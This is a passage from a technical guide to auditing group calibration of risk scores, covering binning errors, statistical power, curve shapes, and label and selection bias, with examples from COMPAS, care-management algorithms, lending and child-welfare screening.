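Biswas recalibrated the scores with isotonic regression, which gives many pictures exactly the same score. The code then sorted the pictures by score and cut the list into 15 bins with equal numbers of pictures. The sorting left tied pictures in their original order, and the file listed real and fake pictures in separate blocks. As a result, pictures with the same score were split between bins containing only real pictures and bins containing only fakes.

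In one case every picture had a score of 0.838, and 83.0 percent were fake, so the correct expected calibration error (ECE) is the difference, 0.008. But the code put real and fake pictures in separate bins, except for one bin that contained both. The bins of real pictures had an error of 0.838 and the bins of fakes an error of 0.162. With no mixed bin, the weighted average would have been 0.277. The mixed bin lowered it to the 0.268 that the code reported.

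Biswas corrected this by putting tied pictures in random order before cutting the bins. Keeping all pictures with the same score in one bin also works and adds no randomness. After Biswas's correction, the ECE of every subgroup fell. For middle-aged people, the worst-calibrated subgroup, it fell from 0.115 to 0.066. The gap between men and women changed sign, and the interval for every gap included zero.

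The corrected audit does not show that the detector is equally calibrated for everyone. The thousands of pictures show only 70 people, which Biswas says is too few to detect gaps of the size that remain. The bootstrap resampled people rather than individual pictures. For age, the worst subgroup's ECE was 0.045 above the ECE for all pictures, with an interval from −0.018 to 0.062.

### "No gap found" and "no large gap"

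Roy and colleagues report a minimum detectable effect beside each result, the smallest gap the test would find with 80 percent power, to show how much can be concluded from a non-significant result. They measure gaps in error rates between groups rather than in calibration, but the problem is the same. The gap by age was 0.113 on average and was not significant for any of the 16 simulated diseases. The minimum detectable effect was 0.33, so the lack of significance is weak evidence that the model treats age groups alike. For 12 of the 15 groupings, the observed gap was below the minimum detectable effect.

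Those minimums are rough because Roy and colleagues calculated them from the smallest group in each grouping and one assumed rate. The gap by disability was 0.095, below its minimum of 0.17, yet it was significant for all 16 diseases.

For an outcome gap at one score, the minimum detectable effect is about

2.80 · √( p(1 − p) · (1/n_A + 1/n_B) ).

With 200 people in A, 50 in B and an outcome rate of about 0.20, the smallest gap a validator can reliably detect is 0.18. The true gap in the running example is only 0.15, so a validator with this sample could easily miss it.

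To claim that two groups are alike, the validator has to choose a margin in advance, meaning the largest gap that would be acceptable for the decision at hand. The data rule out a larger gap only if the whole interval for the difference lies within the margin. With a margin of 0.05, all four combinations of answers are possible:

| People per group at the score | Outcome rates | Gap and 95% interval | Gap found? | Gap above 0.05 ruled out? |
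|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 and 0.22 | 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.13) | No | No |
| 100 | 0.17 and 0.32 | 0.15 (0.03 to 0.27) | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.00 (−0.025 to 0.025) | No | Yes |
| 5,000 | 0.20 and 0.22 | 0.02 (0.004 to 0.036) | Yes | Yes |

The first and last rows have the same observed gap. The small study finds no significant difference but can't rule out a gap of 0.13. The large study finds a significant difference and shows that it is too small to matter by the chosen standard.

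Ruling out a gap takes more data than most validators have for a small group. If the true outcome rate at a given score is 0.20 in both groups, a validator needs about 1,350 people per group at that score to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out a gap above 0.05.

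## Reading the curves: shapes, causes and consequences

Once a validator has good evidence that a gap between two groups' curves is real, the shape of the curves helps show whom the model harms and what might have caused the gap.

### Two ways to read a gap

Readers can compare group curves vertically, to see how much outcome rates differ between groups at the same score, or horizontally, to see how far apart the groups' scores are at the same outcome rate.

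In the plot that Corbett-Davies and Goel drew of COMPAS scores in Broward County, less than 50 percent of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60 percent of the men. Read horizontally, the plot shows that women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, and this two-point difference held across the scale. *Fairness by Gender*, a course notebook from Elements of Data Science that repeats the analysis, puts the difference at one to two points.

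Courts set cut-offs in points, so reading the curves horizontally shows more directly what happens to defendants. If a judge detains everyone who scores 5 or more, women with a 5 go to jail and men with a 4 go free, although those women reoffend only about as often as men with a 3.

The curves for Black and white defendants in Chouldechova's plot roughly coincide, although 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. The same scores are therefore roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. The results are reversed for error rates, which ProPublica compared. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as higher risk, but 32 percent of both men and women.

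All these curves are probably too high. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in the file that ProPublica published and many researchers have used. ProPublica's arrest records end on 1 April 2016, so a two-year follow-up is possible only for people scored by 1 April 2014. The file leaves out people scored later who did not reoffend, but keeps 998 who did. This raises the reoffending rate at every score, and the overall rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent.

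The mistake does not explain the gap between men and women. If the 998 extra people resemble the other reoffenders in score and sex, they multiply the odds of reoffending by about 1.44 at every score. Without them, a rate of 60 percent falls to 51 percent and a rate of 50 percent to 41 percent, so the gap stays about the same. (Reoffending here means a new arrest or charge, which is an imperfect measure of crime.)

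### When a gap changes a decision

For people with a given score, a threshold leads to the wrong decision only if it lies between that score and their group's outcome rate at that score. If the threshold is above both or below both, correcting the score would not change the decision.

Suppose a clinic treats patients whose risk is at least 30 percent. In the running example, members of B with a score of 0.20 have an outcome rate of 32 percent, so the clinic should treat them but does not. There are 600 of them in the population of 10,000, and 192 have the event. The clinic is right not to treat members of A with the same score, because their outcome rate is 17 percent. The model over-predicts for A at every score, but nobody in A receives the wrong decision at this threshold.

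Other thresholds have different effects on the same population:

| Threshold | Wrong decisions in A | Wrong decisions in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | None | 600 people with a score of 0.10 (rate 0.19) go untreated |
| 0.18 | 2,400 people with a score of 0.20 (rate 0.17) receive treatment | 600 people with a score of 0.10 (rate 0.19) go untreated |
| 0.30 | None | 600 people with a score of 0.20 (rate 0.32) go untreated |
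| 0.35 | 700 people with a score of 0.40 (rate 0.34) receive treatment | None |
| 0.50 | None | 300 people with a score of 0.40 (rate 0.54) go untreated |

A wrong decision does more harm the further the outcome rate is from the threshold. Suppose the treatment always prevents the event, and the harm of treating one person equals 0.30 of an event, which makes 30 percent the right threshold. Treating the 600 people in B would prevent 192 events and do harm equal to 180, a net gain of only 12. With a milder treatment and a threshold of 21 percent, the same 600 people would go untreated, but the loss would equal 66 events.

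Who bears the harm also depends on what a high score leads to. If it leads to treatment, under-prediction harms the patients. If it leads to detention or loan refusal, over-prediction harms the people scored, as it does women under COMPAS, while under-prediction mostly harms others, such as crime victims or lenders.

### Five shapes

Groups A and B show a parallel shift. The odds of the event are about 2.3 times as high in B at all three scores, so the curves are almost parallel on the log-odds scale. They do not look parallel on the plot, where the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.20 as the score rises, because a constant odds ratio produces a gap in probability that is widest in the middle of the scale and disappears at the ends. The calibration slopes are nearly equal, but the intercepts are −0.17 for A and 0.65 for B. With this shape, any wrong decisions result in too much treatment in A and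 too little in B, whatever the threshold.

When the slopes differ, one group can suffer both missed and unnecessary treatment. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* tested four COVID-19 models on patients in low- and middle-income countries. The best model had an average slope of 0.85, but the prediction interval for a new country ran from 0.45 to 1.25. If a score of 0.50 is correct in countries at both ends of that interval, then where the slope is 0.45, patients with a score of 0.10 have a risk of 27 percent and those with a score of 0.80 have a risk of 65 percent. Where the slope is 1.25, the risks are 6 and 85 percent. In the first country, a hospital that treats patients with scores of 0.20 or higher would miss many whose risk is above 20 percent, and one that treats at 0.70 or higher would treat many whose risk is below 70 percent.

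Curves that are straight on the log-odds scale and have different slopes must cross somewhere. From the recalibration model, the crossing is at the score where

logit(s) = (α_A − α_B) / (ζ_B − ζ_A).

The crossing matters only if people have scores on both sides of it. If the pooled curve is calibrated, two group curves can cross only on the diagonal, because the pooled rate equals both groups' rates where they meet. Above the crossing, the model under-predicts for the group with the steeper curve and over-predicts for the other. Below it, the errors are reversed. A treatment threshold above the crossing therefore leaves some people in the steeper group without treatment they need, while a threshold below it leads to needless treatment in that group. At the crossing itself, a threshold gives the right decisions for both groups. Crossing curves are easy to miss in a table of averages, because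 each group's errors can cancel out and leave an intercept of 0 and an observed-to-expected ratio of 1, but the calibration slope will be above 1 for the steeper group and below 1 for the other.

Some curves agree over most of the scale and diverge only at high scores. Suppose a group has 5,000 members with a score of 0.10, 4,800 with 0.20 and 200 with 0.50. The model is exactly right at the two lower scores, but 70 percent of the members scored 0.50 have the event. The calibration intercept is 0.03, close to the ideal of 0. The slope is 1.20, which suggests that predictions are not extreme enough throughout the scale, although they are wrong for only 2 percent of the group. The error is harmless at a treatment threshold of 0.30, because all 200 are treated anyway, but at a threshold of 0.60 all 200 go untreated despite their 70 percent event rate.

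A curve can also stop early because the group has no high scores. The intercept and slope then describe only the range where the group has members. If the curve follows the diagonal up to a last score of 0.25, a treatment threshold of 0.30 is right to leave everyone untreated, as far as the scores can show. But if the scores run from 0.05 to 0.25 while the outcome rates run from 0.02 to 0.40, the slope is about 1.9, and even people with a 40 percent risk go untreated. A clinic with sicker patients from that group may also see higher scores that no one has tested for the group.

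### Why people with the same score have different outcome rates

The simplest explanation for different curves is that the same feature values go with different risks in different groups. When the risks are the same, the curves match even if the base rates differ. Suppose a model predicts heart attacks in two towns only from whether a person smokes. Smokers make up 20 percent of the first town and 50 percent of the second. In both towns, 30 percent of smokers and 10 percent of non-smokers have a heart attack. The best possible scores are therefore 0.30 for smokers and 0.10 for non-smokers, and the two towns have identical curves, although their base rates are 14 and 20 percent.

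Suppose that smokers in the second town smoke more cigarettes a day, and 50 percent of them have a heart attack. The best score for a smoker becomes 0.40, the average of 0.30 and 0.50. The curves still meet at a score of 0.10, but at 0.40 the model over-predicts for the first town and under-predicts for the second. More data of the same kind would not help, but recording how many cigarettes each person smokes might, because the outcome could then depend on the features in the same way in both towns.

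Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) derive the general rule in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. If the outcome depends on the features in the same way in every group, the best model without the group label has the same curve for every group. If that dependence differs between groups, this model's curves may differ too, but the best model that includes the label always has equal curves.

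The dependence can differ even when a disease looks the same in every group, if the features are symptoms of the outcome rather than causes of it. The same symptoms then indicate a lower risk in a group where the disease is rarer. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, 50% of one group and 10% of the other had the condition, but sick people had the same pattern of symptoms in both groups, and so did healthy people. The best model without the group label gives a score of 0.30, the average of the two base rates, to everyone whose symptoms are equally common among the sick and the healthy. Their actual outcome rates are 0.50 in the first group and 0.10 in the second.

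Another simulation used a single feature. Each one-unit increase in it raised the log-odds of the outcome by 0.5 in one group and lowered them by 1 in the other. As the rule predicts, the model without the group label was miscalibrated by group, and adding the label fixed this. Pfohl and colleagues found an exception when the two groups' feature values barely overlapped. The model without the label was then calibrated for both groups, because the feature alone was enough to tell them apart.

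Pfohl and colleagues then used Californian census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year and who had public health insurance. When the models did not include race and ethnicity as a predictor, the deviations were small, but they affected nearly every group for insurance and the "Other" category for income. Adding the predictor did not solve the problem for "Other", but fitting a separate model to each group did. They suggest that the category was too small for the shared model to fit it well.

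A poorly fitted model can produce different curves for two groups even when the outcome depends on the features in the same way in both. Suppose a model gives too little weight to kidney disease, and more patients in B than in A have the disease at the same score. B's curve will then be higher, although the model makes the same mistake for every patient with the disease. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, distinguish this from a model that errs differently for similar members of two groups. They found both problems in synthetic data based on an algorithm that selects patients for extra care. The model under-predicted illness in very sick patients whatever their race, and Black patients were over-represented among them. A gap between Black and White patients also remained within sets of similar patients. Comparing whole groups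 cannot separate these two causes, which call for different responses.

Treatment after scoring can also make the groups' curves differ. Suppose everyone with a score of 0.40 has a 40 percent risk if untreated, and treatment halves it. If doctors treat 80 percent of these patients in group A but only 20 percent in group B, the outcome rates will be 24 and 36 percent. The model seems to over-predict for both groups, and more so for A, although its scores were right when the doctors received them. This gap should appear mainly at the high scores that lead to treatment. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) therefore compares each group's scores with an estimate of what would have happened without treatment.

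### Why ordinary training often comes close

In practice, group curves are often close together even though nobody tried to make them equal. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *Group calibration is a byproduct of unconstrained learning*, explain why. Ordinary training minimises a loss such as the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome. Let Δ be the average distance between a group's outcome rate and the pooled rate at the same score. For squared error, they prove that

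Δ ≤ 2 · √(L − L*),

where L is the model's loss and L* is the loss of the best possible model that also knows the group. A model that comes close to the best loss must therefore have nearly equal group curves. This requires a flexible enough model, enough data, and features from which one can roughly predict the group.

Liu and colleagues tested this on census records of 48,842 people, using logistic regression to predict income. The distance between the curves shrank as they added training examples or features. Leaving out sex or race moved the curves only slightly further apart. The groups' 95 percent intervals still overlapped at every tenth of the scale, though overlap is only weak evidence that the curves are equal.

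The theorem also gives little protection to a small group. In the example of A and B, replacing each score with the group's own outcome rate would lower the mean squared error only from 0.1260 to 0.1235. A developer might reasonably decide that a 2 percent improvement isn't worth the trouble. Δ averaged over everyone is only 0.034, even though the model under-predicts B's risk by 9 to 14 percentage points.

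COMPAS overstates women's risk because it does not take sex into account, and women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories. Criminal history is also a poor guide to a defendant's sex, so it cannot make up for the omission. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology company, found a smaller gap of the same kind. The auditors rebuilt the lender's risk model from its own features, without race or gender, and the scores were calibrated for men but slightly too high for women. Adding race and gender raised the AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667, so a developer who judged the model by its AUC would have seen little reason to add them. According to the audit, such miscalibration does not necessarily mean the developers were negligent.

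### Base rates that change after training

A model with equal group curves at first can lose them when the outcome becomes more common in one group. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, point out that ordinary training calibrates each group to its own base rate in the training data. If that base rate changes from π_old to π_new, and people with and without the outcome otherwise look the same as before, the outcome rate at a score s becomes

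logit P(Y=1 | S=s) = logit(s) + logit(π_new) − logit(π_old).

When a disease becomes more common in one group, that group's curve shifts up by the same amount at every score on the log-odds scale. If prevalence rises from 10 to 20 percent, the odds at every score rise by a factor of 2.25, so members with a score of 0.20 then have a risk of 36 percent. The other group's curve does not change.

Kina and Petersen studied models that detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, so models tend to learn that a visible drain is a sign of it. In the training data, 75 percent of the images with a collapsed lung showed a drain, compared with 25 percent of the others. If half the images showed a collapsed lung, the base rate was 75 percent among images with a drain and 25 percent among those without. The test data had a base rate of 50 percent in both groups.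 By the formula, a score of 0.5 should correspond to an outcome rate of 25 percent with a drain and 75 percent without. The plot for one of their models showed errors in these directions, with scores too high for images with a drain and too low for the rest. The effect on ranking can be severe. Another model had an AUC of 0.23, far worse than guessing, when all the sick patients lacked a drain and all the healthy ones had one.

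Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, give reasons why one group's base rate might change, such as new diagnostic criteria that fit the group better or a new contraceptive pill that affects only women. Developers can also cause the shift. If they drop half of one group's positive cases from the training data, they halve that group's odds of a positive outcome in the data, and the model will under-predict for the group in the full population.

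### Removing group information from a model

Some developers leave out the group label and also try to remove every trace of group membership from the model's internal representation of a person. They hope to make the model fairer, but if base rates differ between groups, this rules out calibration within groups.

In the strictest version, the representation has the same distribution in every group, so the scores do too, and every group has the same mean score. But if a model is calibrated for a group, the group's mean score equals its base rate. A model that uses such a representation therefore cannot be calibrated for two groups with different base rates.

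A milder version makes the score distributions of the two groups equal only among people with the same outcome. A given score is then equally strong evidence of the event in both groups, but the groups start from different odds. With base rates of 10 and 30 percent, the odds of the event are 3.9 times as high in the second group at every score, so the curves again differ by a parallel shift.

Parikh and colleagues tested both versions on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. On the Adult census data, the difference between the two groups' recalibration intercepts was 0.32 after ordinary training, 2.12 with the strict version and 1.80 with the milder one. At a score of 0.5, a difference of 2.12 means the odds of the outcome are about eight times as high in one group as in the other. The AUC also fell, from 0.89 to 0.79 with the strict version and 0.86 with the milder one. On the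 Dutch dataset, the difference was already 2.00 after ordinary training, and removing group information raised it only to 2.32 and 2.05. Ordinary training therefore does not always bring the group curves close together.

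## Whether the plotted outcome is the right one

A plot by group compares scores with the outcome on its vertical axis. That outcome is usually one the records contain, such as a medical bill or an arrest, and it may be a poor measure of what the decision is about. The same scores can then pass the calibration check with one outcome and fail it with another.

### One score, two outcomes

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Because places are expensive, the health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used, which also inspired the synthetic data of Modenesi and colleagues. The study used the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients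 at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the following year. When Obermeyer and colleagues plotted actual costs against the score, the curves for Black and White patients nearly coincided, so a validator with only this plot would have passed the algorithm. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

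They then put the number of active chronic conditions on the vertical axis, and the curves diverged. This number is an average rather than an outcome rate, but the comparison works the same way. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 percent. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

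To see how this affected enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a programme without the gap. They replaced the healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

No real algorithm could be expected to reach 46.5 percent, because the swap uses illness counts that nobody knew when the patients received their scores. A fairer comparison is between three new models that Obermeyer and colleagues trained in the same way to predict different outcomes. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

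| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on the outcome it was built for, but the differences in accuracy are modest. The share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first model to the last.

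The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. In those data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a combination of health and cost instead of cost alone cut the excess to 7,758.

### Why predicting cost well produced the gap

Black patients in the study received less care for the same illness. Their care cost $1,801 less a year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, which makes it harder to reach a doctor even with insurance, and lower trust in the health system.

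Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care for a White patient and $1,600 for a Black patient. A perfect prediction of $8,000 then describes a White patient with four conditions or a Black patient with five. Predicting cost more accurately would not remove this difference in illness. As long as spending per condition differs between the groups, a score with the same cost curve for both must have different illness curves.

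Cost is the right outcome for some purposes, such as setting aside money for an insurer's bills next year. The manufacturer's choice of cost was also understandable, since care-management programmes exist partly to save money and other developers predict cost too. But the hospital used the score to find the patients with the greatest health needs, so the illness curves are the ones to check.

### Arrests and offences

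*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) defines label bias as systematic error in measuring the outcome of interest. Besides medical costs, its main example is arrest. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the records show only whether the police arrested the defendant again.

In an invented example, two districts, East and West, have the same number of older and younger people on release. In both, 20 percent of the older people and 40 percent of the younger people commit another offence. The police arrest 60 percent of reoffenders in East and 30 percent in West.

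| | Reoffend, both districts | Arrested in East | Arrested in West | Score from age alone | Scores from age and district |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older people | 20% | 12% | 6% | 0.09 | 0.12 in East, 0.06 in West |
| Younger people | 40% | 24% | 12% | 0.18 | 0.24 in East, 0.12 in West |

A developer who predicts arrest from age alone gets two scores, 0.09 and 0.18. The plot by district then shows that the model under-predicts arrest in East and over-predicts it in West, although people with the same score reoffend equally often in both districts.

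If the developer responds by adding the district as a predictor, both arrest curves move onto the diagonal. But a score of 0.12 now goes to both older people in East, 20 percent of whom reoffend, and younger people in West, 40 percent of whom do. Adding the district therefore makes the score look better calibrated on the plot, even though the score no longer treats the districts alike.

If the police never arrest an innocent person, the arrest rate at a score is the offence rate times the share of offenders they catch:

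P(arrest | S=s, G=g) = P(offence | S=s, G=g) · P(arrest | offence, S=s, G=g).

If the police catch the same share of offenders in both groups, the arrest curves are too low but still show whether the offence curves are equal. If the shares differ, a gap between the arrest curves may reflect policing, and equal arrest curves may hide a gap in offences.

How well arrests measure offending depends on the crime. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites American surveys in which white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. For violent crime, the limited evidence suggests that unequal policing is not a major cause of racial differences in arrests. Since most arrests are for lesser offences, the matching COMPAS curves for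 Black and white defendants are better evidence of calibration for arrest than for crime.

### When another predictor makes the score worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that adding a predictor can make a model worse when the label is biased, though developers often include every predictor they have on the assumption that extra information can only help. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, and so is less likely to offend again. But a model that predicts arrests will use the neighbourhood to raise that person's score.

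Let T be the true outcome, X the original predictors, p₁ the best prediction of the label from X, and p₂ the best prediction after adding one more predictor. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, for mean squared error (MSE) measured against T,

MSE(p₂) − MSE(p₁) ≥ −2 · E[Cov(p₂, T | X)].

The covariance measures whether, among people with the same X, those with a higher p₂ have the true outcome more often. If on average they do not, the right-hand side is zero or positive, so the extra predictor cannot help, and it does harm whenever it changes the predictions. In the example above, adding the district does harm because, among people of the same age, it changes the scores but is unrelated to offending. If the label differs from the true outcome only by random noise, the usual advice that more predictors are better holds.

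Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on a synthetic version of the care-management data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They compared two models that predicted cost. One used 150 predictors, including past costs and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. However many places the program had, using the smaller model enrolled more patients who later had at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients.

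They also fitted models to 25,918 felony arrests in an American county, but simulated the offences because the real ones were unknown. Leaving out whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area improved the ranking of future offenders if people there were assumed to be less likely to offend than others of the same age and arrest record. It worsened the ranking if they were assumed to be sufficiently more likely to offend. Arrest data alone cannot show which assumption is right.

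### Outcomes recorded only for some people

Even an accurate record may cover only some of the people who were scored. A court learns whether a defendant commits a crime before trial only if a judge releases that defendant, and a lender learns about defaults only among people who received loans. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that past bail decisions hide the outcomes that bail risk tools try to predict.

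The missing outcomes can distort the plot because judges decide whom to release partly on information that the score leaves out. If they released people at random, the missing outcomes would do little harm. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the defendants with a score of 0.40 have a stable home and a 20 percent risk of a new offence, while the other half have no stable home and a 60 percent risk. The average risk is 40 percent in both groups, so the score of 0.40 is calibrated for both. Judges release all of these defendants in the first group but only those with a stable home in the second. The outcome rates among released defendants are then 40 and 20 percent, and the plot seems to show that the score is twice the second group's actual risk.

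The same doubt applies to loans. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, the scores rebuilt without race or gender were well calibrated for White, Asian and Hispanic borrowers but too low for Black borrowers, who defaulted more often than predicted. This result covers only people who borrowed. Among all applicants, the gap could be larger or smaller, depending on whom the lender rejected and who turned down its offer.

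### Which kinds of selection keep the curves equal

Selection changes the odds of the outcome at each score by a simple factor:

odds in the data = odds among everyone · P(in the data | Y=1, S=s, G=g) / P(in the data | Y=0, S=s, G=g).

If the factor is 1, the group's curve stays where it was. If all groups share a factor other than 1, equal curves stay equal but move off the diagonal. If the factor differs between groups, selection can create a gap or hide one. In the bail example, the factor is 1 for the first group and 0.375 for the second.

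Pfohl and colleagues work out what this means for a model built on selected data and then used on everyone. The table gives their results for the best possible model that uses the features and the group label.

| What decides who is in the data | Equal group curves among everyone? | Calibrated for every group? |
|---|---|---|
| The features, the group, or both | Yes | Yes |
| The outcome alone | Yes | No |
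| The outcome together with the features, the group, or both | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

The same results hold without the group label if the outcome depends on the features in the same way in every group.

One of their simulations kept 80 percent of the people with the outcome and 40 percent of those without it. This doubles the odds of the outcome in the data, so a score of 0.20 corresponds to an outcome rate of 11 percent in both groups once the people left out are included. Another simulation kept 80 percent of the people without the outcome in both groups, but 50 percent of those with it in one group and 25 percent in the other. A score of 0.20 then corresponds to a rate of 29 percent among everyone in the first group and 44 percent among everyone in the second. Anyone who checked either model on new data selected in the same way would see both groups' curves on the diagonal.

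Bail belongs in the worst row of the table if judges respond to signs of risk that aren't in the model and treat groups differently. If housing were among the features, the bail example would move to the top row, and selection would not change the best model's curves. Real models are more vulnerable to selection than the table suggests. When a model gives a feature the wrong weight, people with the same score have different risks, and selection on that feature can change the curves.

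### Outcomes changed by the decision

In other settings everyone has a recorded outcome, but the decision has altered it. In the earlier example, doctors created a gap between two groups by treating one more often.

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) reports this effect in child-welfare screening. The data covered more than 30,000 calls to a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The outcome was another report about the same case within six months, which an investigation can make less likely. The researchers fitted one model to all the calls and a second only to calls that staff had not investigated, so the second model estimates the risk if nobody investigates, which is what staff need to know.

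The second model looked poorly calibrated by race when checked against the recorded outcomes. Staff had investigated a larger share of the cases involving Black families, and the investigations reduced the number of new reports among those families. After Coston and colleagues adjusted for this, the second model was well calibrated for Black and white families. The first model had looked well calibrated overall on the recorded outcomes, but the adjustment showed that it underestimated risk for both groups.

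To make the adjustment, one estimates two numbers for each case: m, the risk without an investigation, and π, the chance of an investigation. Each case then gets an adjusted outcome, which replaces the recorded one in the plot:

- m, if staff investigated;
- m + (Y − m) / (1 − π), if they did not.

Suppose staff investigate 75 percent of a set of cases whose risk without investigation is 0.40. If m is correct, an uninvestigated case counts as 2.8 when a new report follows and as −1.2 when none does. These values are meaningless for a single family, but the average over all the cases is 0.40. If m is wrongly 0.20, the average is still 0.40, because the uninvestigated cases offset the error. The method is called doubly robust because it works if either of the two estimates is right. The uninvestigated cases may differ from the rest, for instance because staff are more likely to investigate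 when the suspected person has a history of abuse, so plotting them alone would be easier but could be misleading.

The adjustment assumes that the data include everything that affects both the decision and the outcome. No test can confirm this, but Coston and colleagues argue that it is plausible here because their records contain most of what the staff see. The adjustment also assumes that every case has some chance of not being investigated, and that investigating one case does not affect the outcome of another.

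Other evidence supports their conclusion. If staff investigated the highest-scoring half of calls under the second model, they would catch 73 percent of the cases in which a child was later placed outside the home. Under the first model, they would catch only about half. But a new report is an imperfect label. If neighbours and teachers report Black families more readily for the same behaviour, the adjusted curves contain that bias too.

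### Checks and what each assumes

The most direct check is to redraw the plot with a second outcome that is less open to bias, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with illness. A validator of a recidivism score could plot arrests for violent crime separately from arrests for drug offences. The check assumes that the second outcome is measured equally well in every group, which is rarely certain. A chronic condition is recorded only after diagnosis, and the Black patients in the care-management study had fewer outpatient visits than the White patients (4.3 a year against 4.9). If this left more of their illness undiagnosed, the true gap was larger than the plotted one. When the better outcome is expensive to collect, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a small sample.

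Linked records can help when outcomes are missing. A lender may be able to find out whether rejected applicants defaulted on other loans, and a hospital may be able to find out whether patients it never tested for a heart attack later became seriously ill. These substitutes can differ from the missing outcome. For example, a person may repay a mortgage but not a credit card. The validator therefore has to assume that the substitute is related to the missing outcome in a known way, and that the relationship is the same in each group.

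Guessing the missing outcomes from the recorded ones is less promising. Kozodoi and Lessmann (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, tested credit models on randomised-trial data representing all potential borrowers. Inferring outcomes for rejected applicants and adding them to the training data had only modest potential to improve the models. Correcting the evaluation for the missing applicants was more useful.

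Where cases are assigned to decision-makers roughly at random, differences between the decision-makers provide another check. Suppose that 14 percent of released defendants reoffend under judges who release 70 percent of defendants, 16 percent under those who release 80 percent, and 18 percent under those who release 90 percent. Extending the line gives 20 percent for a judge who releases everyone. This assumes that the judges' defendants are alike on average and that the trend continues beyond the most lenient judge. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) used this method with New York City data in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*. Their corrected model, which also removed racial disparities from its inputs, had a mean squared error 12.1 percent lower than a conventional model's. They studied differences in scores between Black and white defendants with the same potential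 for misconduct, not group curves, but say that the tools can be adapted to calibration. Fitting a separate line for every group and score would require a great many cases.

Without such variation, a validator can still calculate bounds. If judges release a share r of the defendants with some score, and a share p of those released reoffend, the rate for everyone lies between r·p and r·p + (1 − r). For the second group in the bail example, this gives 0.10 to 0.60, too wide to show whether a score of 0.40 is right. Assuming that the detained defendants' risk exceeds that of the released ones by at least 0 and at most d narrows the range to

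p ≤ rate for everyone ≤ p + (1 − r) · d.

With d = 0.20, the range is 0.20 to 0.30, so the score is too high. With d = 0.40, the upper end reaches 0.40, and there is no longer evidence of over-prediction.

Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, analysed personal loan applications to a large Australian bank, where a credit score seemed more accurate for people with higher incomes. They report how different borrowers and other applicants would have to be for this disparity to vanish, rather than assuming that the two groups are alike. They call this value the breakdown level. Readers can then judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

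Fogliato and colleagues apply the same reasoning to arrests. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) counts their analysis among the earliest of its kind in research on algorithmic fairness. They calculate how many uncaught white reoffenders it would take to change the result of a calibration test. In the main analysis, they assume that the police make no false arrests and miss no Black reoffenders, so the result is how many more white than Black reoffenders the police would have to miss. COMPAS passes the test on recorded arrests (p = 0.49), but twenty uncaught white reoffenders would be enough to make it fail.

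Those twenty would all need to have scored 8, where the two groups' rates already differ most. When Fogliato and colleagues limited the uncaught reoffenders at each score to a tenth of the recorded ones, it took 30 to change the test result. These are worst cases, so they show that the result is fragile without showing that it is wrong.

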